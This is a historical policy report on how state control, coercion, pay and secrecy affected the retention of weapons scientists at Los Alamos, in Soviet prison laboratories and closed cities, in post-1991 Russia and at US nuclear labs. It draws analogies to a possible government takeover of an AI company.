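While Bradbury was trying to keep staff, many scientists who had left or were leaving were fighting over who would control atomic research. One of the first threats came in September 1945, when the physicist Samuel Allison, speaking for 17 atomic scientists in Chicago, said they would refuse any work whose results they could not share freely. *Use of Atomic Force* (Evening Post, 1945) reports that he added that under strict censorship they would study the colors of butterflies instead. The remark was joking in form, but it was a collective threat to leave, made by people who had other jobs to go to.

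The next month the administration backed the May-Johnson bill, which the War Department had drafted. It would have created a commission with wide control over nuclear research, allowed serving military officers to sit on it, and set severe penalties for security breaches. Many scientists saw the bill as a way to make wartime control permanent. Time's *international heads up* described a "gathering revolt" among them that October. But one of their leaders, Oppenheimer (1954), explained in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols* that he had supported the bill as a temporary measure to end the wartime arrangements quickly.

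Younger scientists did much of the lobbying. Their Federation of American Scientists worked from an attic in Washington under William Higinbotham, who had headed the electronics group at Los Alamos. They had almost no money, and nine out of ten had never voted, according to Time's *The atom bomb ended the war and changed the world*. But members of Congress wanted to hear from people who had built the bomb. The May-Johnson bill stalled, and a Senate committee under Brien McMahon drafted an alternative. The committee's scientific adviser was Condon, who had quit Los Alamos over secrecy. Congress passed McMahon's bill as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946, and a civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on January 1, 1947.

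The scientists won civilian control of atomic energy but largely failed to reduce secrecy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put most information about nuclear weapons under strict control and required the FBI to investigate people who would have access to it. Physicists at Los Alamos still needed clearances, worked behind a fence and faced limits on what they could publish.

It is hard to tell whether the act helped keep people. Bradbury had warned in October 1945 that good scientists might refuse to work under a bad law or a badly chosen commission, and that more would leave the longer Congress took. The staff settled down in the late summer of 1946, when the act passed, but the offer of paid travel home ended in the same weeks, new housing was coming and nearly all the soldiers had gone. The campaign doesn't seem to have drawn people away from the laboratory. Bradbury recalled that the activists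 there had done him no harm.

### Recruitment for the hydrogen bomb

Los Alamos had been studying a hydrogen bomb, potentially far more powerful than the weapons used on Japan, since 1943. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers whether to start a crash program to build one. Oppenheimer chaired the advisory committee, and its members included Fermi and Cyril Smith, two of the division leaders who had left Los Alamos. All eight members present opposed the program, but President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead.

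The decision divided the wartime scientists, though few stayed away for good. Bethe turned down Teller's invitation to join the work in 1949 and spoke publicly against the bomb. He changed his mind after the Korean War began in June 1950, and spent long periods at Los Alamos as a consultant. Fermi had signed a statement condemning the weapon on ethical grounds, but he helped with calculations at Los Alamos in the summer of 1950. Wilson, the last of the eight division leaders to leave, kept out of weapons work. Oppenheimer later denied having urged anyone to refuse. The laboratory moved to a six-day week in March 1950, without orders from Washington, and kept that schedule for almost three years.

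Teller left for Chicago in 1946, came back in 1949 and left again in 1951 after Bradbury refused to put him in charge of the program. Bradbury said his senior staff would have quit if Teller had led it, because they thought he could not keep to one line of work. This was one of the few threats of mass resignation at Los Alamos in those years, and the staff who made it objected to the manager but were willing to build the bomb.

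So many senior people returned partly because, as consultants, they could keep a professorship, publish their other research and go home at the end of the summer. Most of the growth in full-time staff came from new recruits, who knew before they applied that the work was secret and that the government owned the town.

### State control and the other causes of the exodus

The scientists who spoke to the press in early 1946 blamed the Army for the departures. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate who had led work on uranium separation, told Time that people were going where they did not have to pass armed guards and could read reports on related work. Allison said the Army wanted to pay scientists to produce things and keep quiet. Teller called the situation at Los Alamos "catastrophic" and said that only a handful of scientists remained. More than a handful remained, but he was close to right if he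 meant the famous ones. These men were also lobbying Congress at the time, which gave them a reason to emphasize military control rather than a better salary in Chicago.

Truslow and Smith give secrecy much less weight. None of their five descriptions of the staff mentions it, although elsewhere they call nuclear scientists' attitude toward a weapons laboratory a problem that often had no solution. They had their own reason to prefer explanations that did not involve the laboratory's purpose.

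The timing counts against state control as the main cause of the departures. The Army's rules were strictest during the war, when hardly anyone left, and had begun to loosen by the time of the exodus. When the war ended in August 1945, people lost their main reason for putting up with the secrecy and isolation, universities began to bid for them, and soldiers could look forward to discharge. Physicists left other wartime laboratories too, including the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which developed radar under civilian management and lost its staff to universities in the same months. But its staff had to leave because the government was closing it, so their departures show only that academics had somewhere to go.

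Bad housing and the water shortage mattered more to the people who were still undecided. In February 1946 the water pipes froze for weeks, and residents filled buckets from trucks that brought water up from the Rio Grande. The Atomic Archive's *After Trinity* calls this "the final demoralizing blow." By then seven of the eight division leaders had left. Bartman lists Bethe among those who left because of that winter's hardships, but the official list has him leaving on January 2, a month before the pipes froze. Water was already short in early January, so the shortage may have played some part, but Bethe was on leave from Cornell and would probably have returned anyway.

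Living conditions, however, were partly a result of state control. Groves had accepted a remote site partly for secrecy, and the Army ran the town. Truslow and Smith write that Army administration and an employer whose offices were in California had irritated people so much that many saw leaving as the only solution. A civilian laboratory near a city would have spared them most of this irritation.

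Peace and the appeal of university work therefore probably explain most of the departures, including nearly all of the soldiers'. State control had more influence on which senior scientists would come back, and on what terms. Many were willing to do secret weapons work for a summer or a year, but far fewer would make it their only job. If a government took over an AI company in an emergency, the number of researchers who stayed through the first months might be a poor guide to how many would stay later. Those who accepted military rules because they feared a rival state could leave in large numbers once the danger seemed to have passed, even if the government had relaxed the rules by then.

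## Soviet state science: closed cities, prison laboratories and emigration after 1991

After 1945 Los Alamos had to compete with universities and companies for staff, but Soviet weapons laboratories had no such rivals. The state owned every employer, controlled the border and, from 1940 to 1956, could prosecute workers who quit a job without permission. It funded basic research through block grants to the Academy of Sciences, as Issues in Science and Technology's *Science in the New Russia* describes, so a scientist who fell out with an institute could not take funding elsewhere. In the rule W + V ≥ O − C, the Soviet state had reduced the outside option almost to zero. It still paid and housed its weapons scientists better than almost anyone else, which suggests that it didn't think preventing them from leaving was enough to get good work from them.

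### Prison laboratories

The secret police ran the harshest version of the system, the prison laboratories known as sharashkas. A secret circular of May 1930 instructed industry to use engineers convicted of "wrecking," the Soviet term for sabotage, on police premises. *From Bounded to Juxtapositional* (David-Fox, 2016) summarizes the work of the historian Asif Siddiqi, who found that the practice peaked in the early 1930s, during the Great Terror later that decade, and in the late 1940s. Each peak coincided with a purge of educated people.

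Specialists sent to a sharashka had first been arrested, nearly always on a political charge. Nuriev (2020), in *Labour equivalent to a feat*, uses archives and prisoners' memoirs to reconstruct the history of a sharashka at an aircraft engine works in Kazan. Police arrested Vasily Lapshin, a manufacturing engineer, in November 1936 because they suspected his sister's husband, a German citizen, of spying. They held Lapshin for two years before giving him a five-year sentence, then sent him to a labor camp and a Moscow prison before he reached Kazan. Nuriev regards this path as typical.

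Siddiqi found that the police sometimes chose whom to arrest by profession, for example geologists for mining camps. In most of the famous cases, they seem to have arrested people for other reasons and noticed their usefulness later. Aleksei Charomsky had designed a diesel bomber engine that turned out to have faults. The factory and the research institute blamed each other, and the police arrested Charomsky and several assistants. The air force needed the engine, so the police then put him in charge of fixing it.

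Once the police had a project, they searched the camps for people with the right skills. Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* describes the same method on a larger scale in uranium mining, where 2,295 selected prisoners were working in Central Asia by August 1945. Nikolai Timofeev-Ressovsky, one of the world's leading radiation geneticists, nearly starved in a camp before officials found him and put him in charge of a department in a prison laboratory in the Urals.

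The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev had a similar escape. The police arrested him on June 27, 1938, and he received a ten-year sentence. His interrogators broke his jaw, according to HistoryNet, and he lost all his teeth to scurvy in Siberia. Meanwhile Andrei Tupolev, the country's best-known aircraft designer, was running a design bureau in Moscow as a prisoner, and the police asked him to list the specialists he needed. Leonid Kerber, a fellow prisoner, later recalled that Tupolev feared the list would cause new arrests and named only people he knew were already in custody. Korolev joined the bureau in September 1940. According to NASA (2013), Tupolev had requested him.

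Life in a sharashka was far better than in a camp, and the prisoners did roughly the work they would have done in freedom. Nuriev estimates that the Kazan bureau had 25 to 35 prisoner specialists and 20 to 25 free employees. The prisoners held the senior engineering jobs, and the free staff did junior technical work. Free employees had to promise in writing to discuss nothing but the job, and could not ask a prisoner's surname. The aircraft ministry set the bureau's tasks, while the secret police supplied its chief, typically an officer with some technical education who understood little of the prisoners' designs.

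Prisoners could hope to earn their release by finishing a project. Vladimir Petlyakov went free in 1940 after his team produced the aircraft that became the Pe-2 dive bomber, and Tupolev was released in July 1941. Korolev worked on Tupolev's Tu-2 bomber, then moved to Kazan and led a group that fitted auxiliary rocket engines to aircraft. RussianSpaceWeb's *Sergei Korolev* dates his parole to July 27, 1944. He stayed at the plant as a free employee. In June 1945 the director of the Kazan works asked for the release of prisoners whose improvements to an aircraft engine had increased speed by 30 to 40 kilometers an hour in flight tests, and for their convictions to be erased.

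Some of these designs were very good. HistoryNet calls the Tu-2 superb, and Soviet factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. But the same men had designed successful aircraft before their arrest, and nobody can say how much sooner they would have finished these if they had stayed free. The police also shot people whose skills the state needed, including Georgy Langemak, chief engineer of Korolev's institute, who had helped develop the rockets that the army later fired from Katyusha launchers. David-Fox describes a leadership that behaved for decades as if forced labor cost little or nothing. Industrial managers knew it had a cost because the police had taken their engineers, and their complaints contributed to a temporary closure of the sharashkas after 1931.

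Arrests also ruined relations between people who later had to work together. Korolev's superior at Kazan was Valentin Glushko, who had denounced him according to NASA, though HistoryNet attributes the denunciation to a colleague who took over their institute. Korolev and Glushko loathed each other throughout the space program. Siddiqi argues that the sharashkas influenced Soviet technology long after they closed, because former prisoners ran much of Cold War weapons research and were accustomed to extreme secrecy and strict hierarchy. Korolev did his most important work after his release, including the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957.

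### The closed cities

Most Soviet weapons scientists were never prisoners, but lived in closed cities that the state built from the late 1940s, often with convict labor. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the planners borrowed physical isolation and deliberately obscure names from the camps. Maps omitted the nuclear cities, and officials referred to them by names such as Chelyabinsk-45, which combined a postal code with the name of a town that might be a hundred kilometers away. Visitors needed a pass, and residents needed permission to leave. In the early years, many residents could not leave even for a holiday. The missile cities had less strict rules, and most appeared on maps.

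The state filled the research posts partly by assignment. Soviet graduates had to spend three years in a job that a commission chose for them, and the weapons institutes had an early pick from the best departments. After the three years, a specialist could in principle ask to leave, but many didn't want to. *Russia's Nuclear and Missile Complex* (Tikhonov 2001), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes higher pay in the closed cities, generally free housing, and shops with far better food and goods than elsewhere in the country, at reasonable prices. Life there was more comfortable than in the poor regions around them. A physicist who moved back to Leningrad might have waited years for a flat.

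Scientists in the closed cities also had more room to disagree. Around 1950, the physicist Lev Altshuler told a commission checking political loyalty at Arzamas-16, the main bomb laboratory, that he rejected the party's condemnation of genetics. Biologists elsewhere were losing their jobs for this opinion, but Altshuler kept his because the laboratory's scientific director appealed to Lavrenty Beria, the secret police chief who ran the bomb project. Beria was willing to overlook the opinion because the project needed Altshuler. This freedom was a favor that lasted only as long as the state needed the scientist. Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had more of it than almost anyone until 1968, when he let an essay on coexistence with the West appear abroad and the authorities took away his clearance within weeks.

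Civilian researchers had a milder form of the same bargain. Schweitzer (2000), in *Swords into Market Shares*, counts 65 science cities, some closed and some open, with three million people in all. The best known was Akademgorodok in Siberia, where much of the published work was theoretical. Its scientists made sure to tell visiting officials that practical benefits were near.

### Scientists who refused

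Pyotr Kapitsa had spent 13 years at Cambridge when he visited home in 1934 and the Soviet government refused to let him go back. It then built him an institute in Moscow and bought his equipment from Cambridge. After a bitter year or two he worked well there, and he used his standing to protect others. When the police arrested the theoretical physicist Lev Landau in 1938, Kapitsa wrote to Stalin and other leaders, personally guaranteed Landau's conduct, and got him released after a year.

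In August 1945 Stalin put Kapitsa on the committee for the atomic bomb, and by November Kapitsa had asked to be released. He wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton without understanding the score, and he thought it was a mistake to copy the American design when Soviet physicists might find a cheaper route. He made no moral objection to the bomb in his letters. Stalin let him go, but in 1946 Kapitsa lost his institute, and he spent years doing experiments in an outbuilding at his country house. He got the institute back in 1955.

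Landau disliked weapons work from the start but did not dare refuse it. He led calculations for the atomic and hydrogen bombs and won state prizes for them. When Stalin died in March 1953, Landau told a colleague that he was no longer afraid and would stop, and he left within months. A 1957 secret police report, based on informers, quotes him calling himself a "learned slave." For about seven years, any personnel record would have shown a highly productive weapons scientist, even though he stayed out of fear.

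Few scientists had Kapitsa's fame or Landau's luck in outliving Stalin, and by the 1970s those who wanted to escape state control were more likely to try to leave the country. They needed an exit visa, which officials could refuse on the grounds that the applicant knew state secrets. Officials sometimes refused people whose secret work was trivial or many years old. Applicants usually lost their jobs when they applied. Alexander Lerner, a specialist in control systems, applied in 1971 and got out in 1988. The electrochemist Veniamin Levich waited six years. In 1972 the government also imposed a tax of several years' salary on emigrants with degrees, but it stopped collecting it the next year under American pressure. Sakharov never asked to emigrate, but when he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1975, the government would not let him travel to collect it because he knew state secrets.

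Refusing exit visas on grounds of secrecy kept some scientists in the country, but it must have deterred others from taking secret work. A young scientist who thought of emigrating one day, as many Jewish scientists did, had good reason to turn down any job that required a clearance. The weapons institutes were already prejudiced against hiring Jews by then, so it is hard to say how much talent they lost this way.

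### Pay and barriers after 1991

When the Soviet Union collapsed, the nuclear cities lost their privileges first. By the mid-1990s wages there were small and often months late, and NTI, a US nuclear security organization, records repeated strikes over back pay. In October 1996 the director of the bomb laboratory at Snezhinsk killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff.

The barriers to leaving were removed less evenly than the privileges. A law that took effect in 1993 gave ordinary citizens the right to leave, so a university mathematician could go wherever someone would hire him. But a 1996 Russian law let the state stop people with access to important secrets from traveling abroad for five years after they last handled those secrets, or ten in some cases. The nuclear cities kept their fences, and Russia still had 38 closed cities in 2019. The period after 1991 is therefore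 fairly good evidence of what happens in civilian science when privileges and barriers are removed together, but only partial evidence for weapons science.

Two surveys asked weapons scientists what they would do. Tikhonov, a migration sociologist, surveyed five nuclear cities and three missile enterprises. In the nuclear cities, 62% of employees earned less than $50 a month, 58% of specialists had to take a second job, and 89% said living conditions had worsened since 1992. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber 2005) reports a survey that asked over 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at twenty institutes about countries such as North Korea and Iran.

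| Group | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cities (Tikhonov) | Would like to work outside Russia | 14% |
| Nuclear cities (Tikhonov) | Interested in moving "any place at all" | 6% |
| Missile enterprises (Tikhonov) | Would like to emigrate | 25% |
| Missile enterprises (Tikhonov) | Would work in another country's military complex | 21% |
| Twenty institutes (Ball and Gerber) | Would consider working in a "rogue" state | about 20% |

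Even on $50 a month, six out of seven specialists in the nuclear cities did not say they wanted to work abroad. Some may have been careful about what they told an interviewer in a town with a security service office. The missile staff, who lived in or near open cities, were more willing to go, although fewer of them (28%) had needed a second job. This is some evidence that something other than money kept people in the closed cities, perhaps because those who chose to live there had always been more attached to the work.

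Ball and Gerber's sample leaves out the people who designed nuclear warheads because, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, the atomic energy ministry would not let the researchers into its institutes. The Western aid program that the survey was meant to evaluate also funded it, which is a reason to treat the survey's favorable verdict on the program with some care. "Would consider" is also weak wording, since a scientist might briefly consider a job in Tehran and then turn it down because of his children's schooling.

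### Where scientists went

Very few weapons specialists did what the surveys had led Western governments to fear. Tikhonov's study records one attempt by a large group, in 1992, when Russian officials took missile experts from the city of Miass off a plane bound for North Korea. It found no concrete evidence of other attempts, but there were some. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported that a foreign expert with long experience in his own country's nuclear weapons program had worked in Iran from about 1996 to 2002, ostensibly on making industrial diamonds. One such person can matter a great deal, and a count of emigrants misses any advice sent by fax. Still, the known cases are very few compared with the fifth of respondents who told Ball and Gerber they would consider such work.

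Those who did emigrate from the closed cities mostly went to the West and Israel, the defense analyst Alexander Pikayev told Dawn (*Leftover nuclear nightmares*, 2001). Konstantinova's *Emigration from closed administrative-territorial formations of the nuclear industry in the 1990s* (2023) found that emigration from the nuclear cities was fairly limited, peaked in 1996 and then declined. About 60% of the emigrants left for good, and most were under forty. Among the scientists, frustration at being unable to use their abilities was an important motive.

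Civilian scientists emigrated in larger numbers, and the best evidence concerns mathematicians. George Borjas and Kirk Doran, in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), traced them through their publications. Slightly more than 1,000 left after the collapse, nearly a tenth of the profession, and about a third of these settled in the United States. The emigrants had published more than the colleagues who stayed. Their arrival was concentrated in a few specialties, and it caused Americans already working in those specialties to publish less and move more often to weaker universities. The short-run limit on jobs in host countries probably kept some Soviet mathematicians at home who wanted to leave.

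Many departures were temporary or began that way. At the Ioffe Institute, a leading physics institute in St. Petersburg, about 100 of 1,200 scientists were abroad at any given time, according to a committee of the US National Academies, and nobody knew how many would come back.

But emigration was a small part of the loss. According to official statistics, the number of researchers in Russia fell from about 990,000 in 1990 to 426,000 in 2000. Estimates of how many emigrated vary widely, because many left on short contracts, but they are in the tens of thousands. Most of the others who left research retired or took other jobs in Russia. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe the same split, with many of the leading scientists going abroad and thousands of others leaving science. Institute directors told the National Academies committee that they had lost many of their best people to commercial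 jobs with no technical content. The committee judged this more harmful than emigration, because the institutes lost young people in particular, and at several of them the average age was by then over 50. Schweitzer notes that few people at the weapons laboratories sold secrets, but tens of thousands also left to try to make money elsewhere.

Mathematicians emigrated much more readily than bomb designers, partly because the designers faced travel restrictions. Secrecy also meant that a warhead designer had little work he could show a foreign employer, and a flat in a closed city was hard to sell because outsiders could not move in. Together, these effects of Soviet secrecy kept people in place for years after the state had stopped paying them. No survey separates these reasons from one another, or from pride in the work.

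### Grants that kept scientists in research

Foreign donors tried to keep Soviet scientists in science, and one program allows an unusually reliable estimate of the effect of small grants. Shortly after the Soviet collapse, the financier George Soros paid emergency grants to over 28,000 scientists. Each grant was about $500, many months' pay for a Russian researcher at the time. To qualify, a scientist needed a set number of recent papers in good journals. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2017) compared scientists who narrowly met this requirement with those who narrowly missed it. The two groups should have been similar in ability and ambition, so a later difference between them can reasonably be attributed to the grant.

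The grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the cutoff and made them significantly more likely to stay in science, and the effects lasted. An earlier version, Ganguli (2011), used a database of journal articles to track the same scientists' locations as well as their publications. Scientists far above the cutoff may have responded differently, since they were the ones with offers from abroad.

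At $500 each, 28,000 grants come to about $14 million. Such small grants had a large effect because the scientists were so poor and had few good alternatives in Russia, and Ganguli contrasts the result with other studies in which grants had negligible effects. It would be wrong to expect a similar effect from a small bonus at a frontier AI lab. But the finding does suggest that many of the Russians who left research in those years would have stayed if it had paid them barely enough to live on, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they had worked in research only because they had to.

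Western governments ran a separate program for weapons scientists, the International Science and Technology Center, which paid them to do civilian research in Russia. Ball and Gerber concluded that such aid made scientists less willing to consider working for a rogue state. They could not randomize who received grants, and the institutes that won them may have employed people who were already friendlier to the West.

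### Russia since 2022

Good figures on how many scientists have left Russia since the invasion of Ukraine are scarce. Novaya Gazeta Europe, a Russian newspaper in exile, searched a voluntary international register of researchers and reported in early 2024 that at least 2,500 had left. This is less than 1% of Russia's researchers, but many scientists have no entry in the register or never update it.

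The treatment of scientists who remain is better documented. In 2022 and 2023 the security service arrested three senior specialists in high-speed aerodynamics from a single institute in Novosibirsk for treason. Their colleagues objected publicly in an open letter, which was rare in wartime Russia. They wrote that the men had only given talks and published papers that the institute had cleared, and that the best students were now refusing to join the institute and young employees were leaving science.

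S&P Global reported a warning from the Russian Nuclear Society that Rosatom, the state nuclear company that also runs the weapons laboratories, needs to hire around 57,000 graduates by 2030. At its recent rate of 3,000 a year, it would hire about a third of that number. The shortage has several causes, including small birth cohorts and a large program of new reactors, so it doesn't measure how reluctant graduates are to work in closed cities. Rosatom is responding by spending heavily on the nuclear cities. Although the state can forbid its nuclear specialists to travel, it again has to improve their towns to attract them.

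### What coercion achieved and what a democracy could copy

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States, and a crude thermonuclear device in 1953. Coercion let the state send good physicists to remote places quickly and keep them there. But the project also had the American plutonium design, which spies had supplied, and the state gave it whatever it asked for. Many of the physicists also believed in the work, and Sakharov wrote that he had thought it essential to a balance of power. It is therefore impossible to tell how many would have come and stayed without compulsion, though the American example suggests that a good number would have.

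A democracy could offer much of what the closed cities did, including high pay, good housing, first-rate equipment and some protection from bureaucrats. Los Alamos used most of these after 1945. Governments can also pay for someone's training in return for several years of service, as military academies do, which is a voluntary version of the Soviet graduate assignment. Travel limits for people with secrets are harder to reconcile with a free society, although China already restricts foreign trips by some AI researchers. Arrest and forced labor are incompatible with democracy.

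The lawful measures would retain fewer people in a country where researchers can choose between employers. To copy the Soviet monopoly, a government would have to control both the border and every serious AI lab in the country, and few governments would attempt that outside a major war.

Compulsion would also work poorly in AI research. In a sharashka the authorities could judge the result without understanding the design, because they could test whether a bomber reached its promised speed. Some AI work can be tested in a similar way, such as by a model's score on a benchmark. But a supervisor can't measure what is lost when a researcher doesn't mention a promising idea or chooses a dull experiment over a good one. Landau did the calculations he was given, but nobody knows what else he might have suggested if he had wanted the bomb to work.

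## Attrition records from US national laboratories and defense research

Unlike Landau, physicists at US weapons laboratories can resign at any time, so their departures are better evidence of what scientists want. The contractors that run the country's nuclear weapons sites employ about 59,000 people. In most years around 7% of them leave, about the same share as in the federal government as a whole.

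### The nuclear weapons sites, 2018 to 2023

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, collected the figures in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024). The NNSA is the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. The table gives attrition in percent at six sites that GAO does not name. At least three are factories or test sites rather than design laboratories. The average weights each site equally.

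| Fiscal year | Lowest site | Highest site | Average of six sites | Energy Department | Federal government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 6.7 |
| 2019 | 5.9 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 6.9 |
| 2020 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 7.4 | 6.2 |
| 2021 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 6.9 |
| 2022 | 9.0 | 12.4 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 8.3 |
| 2023 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |

At these average rates, about 62% of the people employed at the start of fiscal 2018 would still have been there six years later, if everyone had been equally likely to leave. Retirements made up between a quarter and somewhat over half of attrition, depending on the site, so in a year with 7% attrition perhaps 3% to 5% of staff quit or lost their jobs. The contractors calculate attrition by dividing departures by the number of staff at the start of the year rather than the average over the year, but this makes little difference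 at sites that grow slowly.

In 2022, when Americans were quitting their jobs in record numbers after the pandemic, attrition at the weapons sites rose by 3.4 percentage points, while the rate for the federal government rose by only 1.4. People who had accepted clearances, fences and remote towns still left when other employers offered them more. The NNSA responded by letting the contractors raise pay mid-year. Attrition then fell back to its old level, and NNSA officials credited the raises. They may be partly right, but an easing job market could explain the whole decline, since the sites' rate fell by about 2 points more than the government's in 2023 after rising by 2 points more in 2022.

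GAO found no private industry that matched the contractors, so it used professional and business services as the nearest substitute. Employers in that category lost between 58% and 65% of their workers each year from 2018 to 2023, and manufacturers lost between 32% and 41%. These rates are far higher than those at the weapons sites, partly because they include seasonal, hourly and short-term workers. When one contractor counted its own temporary staff, its attrition rate more than doubled, to about 25%. The gap in attrition between weapons scientists and salaried scientists at private companies must therefore be much smaller than the gap between the weapons sites and these industries.

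### Pay approvals and recruitment

A contractor can't match a rival's offer across its whole workforce on its own authority, because the NNSA must approve changes in pay or benefits that raise costs or set a precedent. The agency's guidance lists more than 40 kinds of action that need approval or review. Officials carefully considered one request for paid paternity leave because other sites might then ask for it too. Three of the six contractors in the study complained about the process, and one said a decision could take three to six months.

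NNSA officials said they aimed to decide within 60 days of a contractor's official request, but long discussion of a draft sometimes came first. They did not track how long decisions took. GAO reported that in April 2025, almost a year after its auditors had recommended tracking, the NNSA was still considering which tools to use. Company representatives said they could compete on base salary but not on bonuses and stock options. If the government ran an AI lab under the same rules, a rival could hire a whole team before the lab's managers had permission to make a counteroffer.

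Even so, the sites found the people they needed. Each contractor whose staffing GAO could compare with its plans had at least 93% of its planned staff in every year covered. Outside candidates accepted between 80% and 93% of job offers. The contractors' total headcount grew from 52,500 in fiscal 2019 to 59,400 in fiscal 2022, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024), so they expanded through the worst year for attrition. But the acceptance rate leaves out everyone who never applied, including foreign citizens who cannot get the clearance needed for weapons work.

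The federal employees who supervise the contractors leave somewhat more often. A companion GAO volume, also called *National Nuclear Security Administration*, includes transfers to other agencies in its measure of their attrition. By that measure, NNSA attrition exceeded the government-wide rate in eight of the ten years from 2013 to 2022, and reached 11.2% in 2022. About half of the 1,700 people who left over the decade retired, and only 22 left involuntarily. Retirements stayed at around 100 a year or fewer after 2014, but other voluntary departures rose from 55 in 2018 to 126 in 2022.

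In exit surveys from 2021 and 2022, federal staff complained of understaffing and too little time for life outside work, though the NNSA did not report how many made each complaint. Managers also cited pay, the cost of living near Los Alamos and Livermore, and the impossibility of doing classified work at home. The contractors run exit surveys too, but the NNSA did not collect the results. Neither study lists objections to nuclear weapons among the reasons for leaving, probably because people with strong objections rarely take these jobs.

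The NNSA has also done little to plan for the scientists it will need later. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2026) examined a 20-year plan for research at the weapons sites and found that the agency had ranked 46 investments in facilities. The agency had also collected estimates of the research workforce it would need, but had not fully assessed what that workforce would cost and had no plans to do so. Officials explained the difference by saying that they had a deadline for the facilities.

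### Age, service and field in defense laboratories

The Defense Department runs its own research laboratories, and many of their scientists are civil servants. In *The Civilian Science and Engineering Workforce in Defense Laboratories*, Seng and Flattau counted about 35,400 civilian scientists and engineers in 2008. They gave no attrition rates, but their age profiles give a rough idea of how long people stay. People born in 1962 were the largest age group in 1988, when they were 26, and still the largest in 1998 and 2008. That would be very unlikely if most recruits left after a few years, though some of the group may have joined in mid-career. The 2008 profile also has a dip between the ages of 35 and 45, which Seng and Flattau attribute to turnover and a hiring freeze in the 1990s, so a few years without hiring can leave a laboratory short of experienced people two decades later.

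Government employees are most likely to leave at the start or end of their careers. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, attrition across the federal government was highest among people under 30 and over 60, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Recent trends in quits and retirements in the federal workforce*. Brien, in *Turnover Among the Civil Service Components of the Department of Defense*, found the same early- and late-career pattern among the department's medical and acquisition staff. GAO also noted high attrition among employees with less than five years' service at the Kansas City plant, which makes non-nuclear parts for warheads. Some young employees probably leave because they find that government work doesn't suit them, so the people who remain are increasingly those who are suited to it.

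Most Air Force scientists and engineers who could have retired on a pension kept working. According to the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force in need of researchers*, 16.5% of those eligible retired in 2009, 27.7% in 2012 and 18.9% in 2013.

Attrition can rise sharply in a particular field when private companies suddenly want its researchers' skills. *Defense Labs Disappearing?* (2003) reports a study of the Naval Research Laboratory's fiber-optics group by Don DeYoung, who worked with the laboratory. Companies hired away 20 of the group's 26 researchers in 18 months. Such a loss would barely change the attrition rate of a whole laboratory. AI researchers are in a similar position because companies want exactly their skills, whereas average attrition rates at weapons sites include many people with few outside options.

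### Los Alamos changes operator

Every few years the government gives the contract for a laboratory to a new operator, and the staff must decide whether to stay. The University of California had run Los Alamos since 1943. After a series of security and management failures, Congress ordered the government to open the contract to bids. On June 1, 2006, a private company whose owners included the university and the engineering firm Bechtel took over. APS News (2006) reported that morale had been extremely low before the change, and that the operator's fee would rise from about $9 million a year to as much as $79 million.

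The new company tried to change as little as possible for staff. It promised all existing employees a job at the same salary, though not always the same job, its spokesman told the Daily Bruin (2006). The NNSA ruled that the benefits were "substantially equivalent" to the university's, and employees had about 60 days to respond to their job offers, according to a notice from Los Alamos National Laboratory. By mid-May about 95% had responded. Physics Today's *No brain drain seen at Los Alamos lab* (2006) presented this as a sign that fears of an exodus were wrong. But the 95% could include refusals, so it is not an acceptance rate.

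The University of California counted 6,532 active Los Alamos employees who moved their pensions to the new operator's plan. More than that took jobs with the new operator, because some who did left their accrued pensions with the university. Livermore went through the same change on October 1, 2007, and only about 3,900 of its employees moved their pensions, according to university records. Livermore still had more than 7,000 employees the following March, so many must have accepted jobs without moving their pensions.

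Some people who disliked the change had already left. About 3% of Los Alamos staff retired in fiscal 2003 and 3.1% in fiscal 2004. The Daily Nexus reported that in fiscal 2005, while the university was preparing its bid, 178 people had declared their retirement and another 298 retirements were pending. If all of them retired, the total would be about 6% of the staff, nearly twice the previous year's. They left under the old employer because they did not know what the new one would do to their pensions and projects. A count of departures starting on June 1, 2006 would have missed them. Researchers at an AI company who expected a takeover could likewise leave while their shares still had a market price.

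Later changes of operator led few employees to leave. When a new company took over two nuclear weapons plants in 2014, Y-12 in Tennessee and Pantex in Texas, 70 employees turned down its job offers (Jacobson, 2014, *With the Completion of Y-12/Pantex Looming*). That was around 1% of the plants' staff.

These cases are reassuring about a change of employer, but they are much weaker evidence about a change to state control. The government already owned Los Alamos and decided its program, and nearly everyone there kept the same work, salary and clearance. The closest equivalent at an AI lab would be a different company being brought in to run it some years after the government had taken over.

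### Buyouts and layoffs at Livermore and Los Alamos

The change of operator at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory soon led to job losses. The new company had to pay taxes that the university had not, and its medical and pension costs were higher. The laboratory's director, George Miller, told a Senate subcommittee in April 2008 that these costs and inflation had added $200 million to expenses, as Lobsenz reported in Defense Daily. The laboratory told its staff that its federal budget for the year had also fallen, by $100 million.

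*Layoffs Likely at Livermore Lab* (Mason, 2008) reported that Livermore's managers first sought 750 permanent employees who would volunteer to leave with severance pay, but only 215 left on March 14, 2008. The staff knew that layoffs would probably follow if too few people volunteered, so the low number suggests that most wanted to stay, although a poor job market and the wish to keep a pension growing may have mattered as much as affection for the laboratory. In May, Livermore announced that it would lay off 440 scientists and up to 100 other workers.

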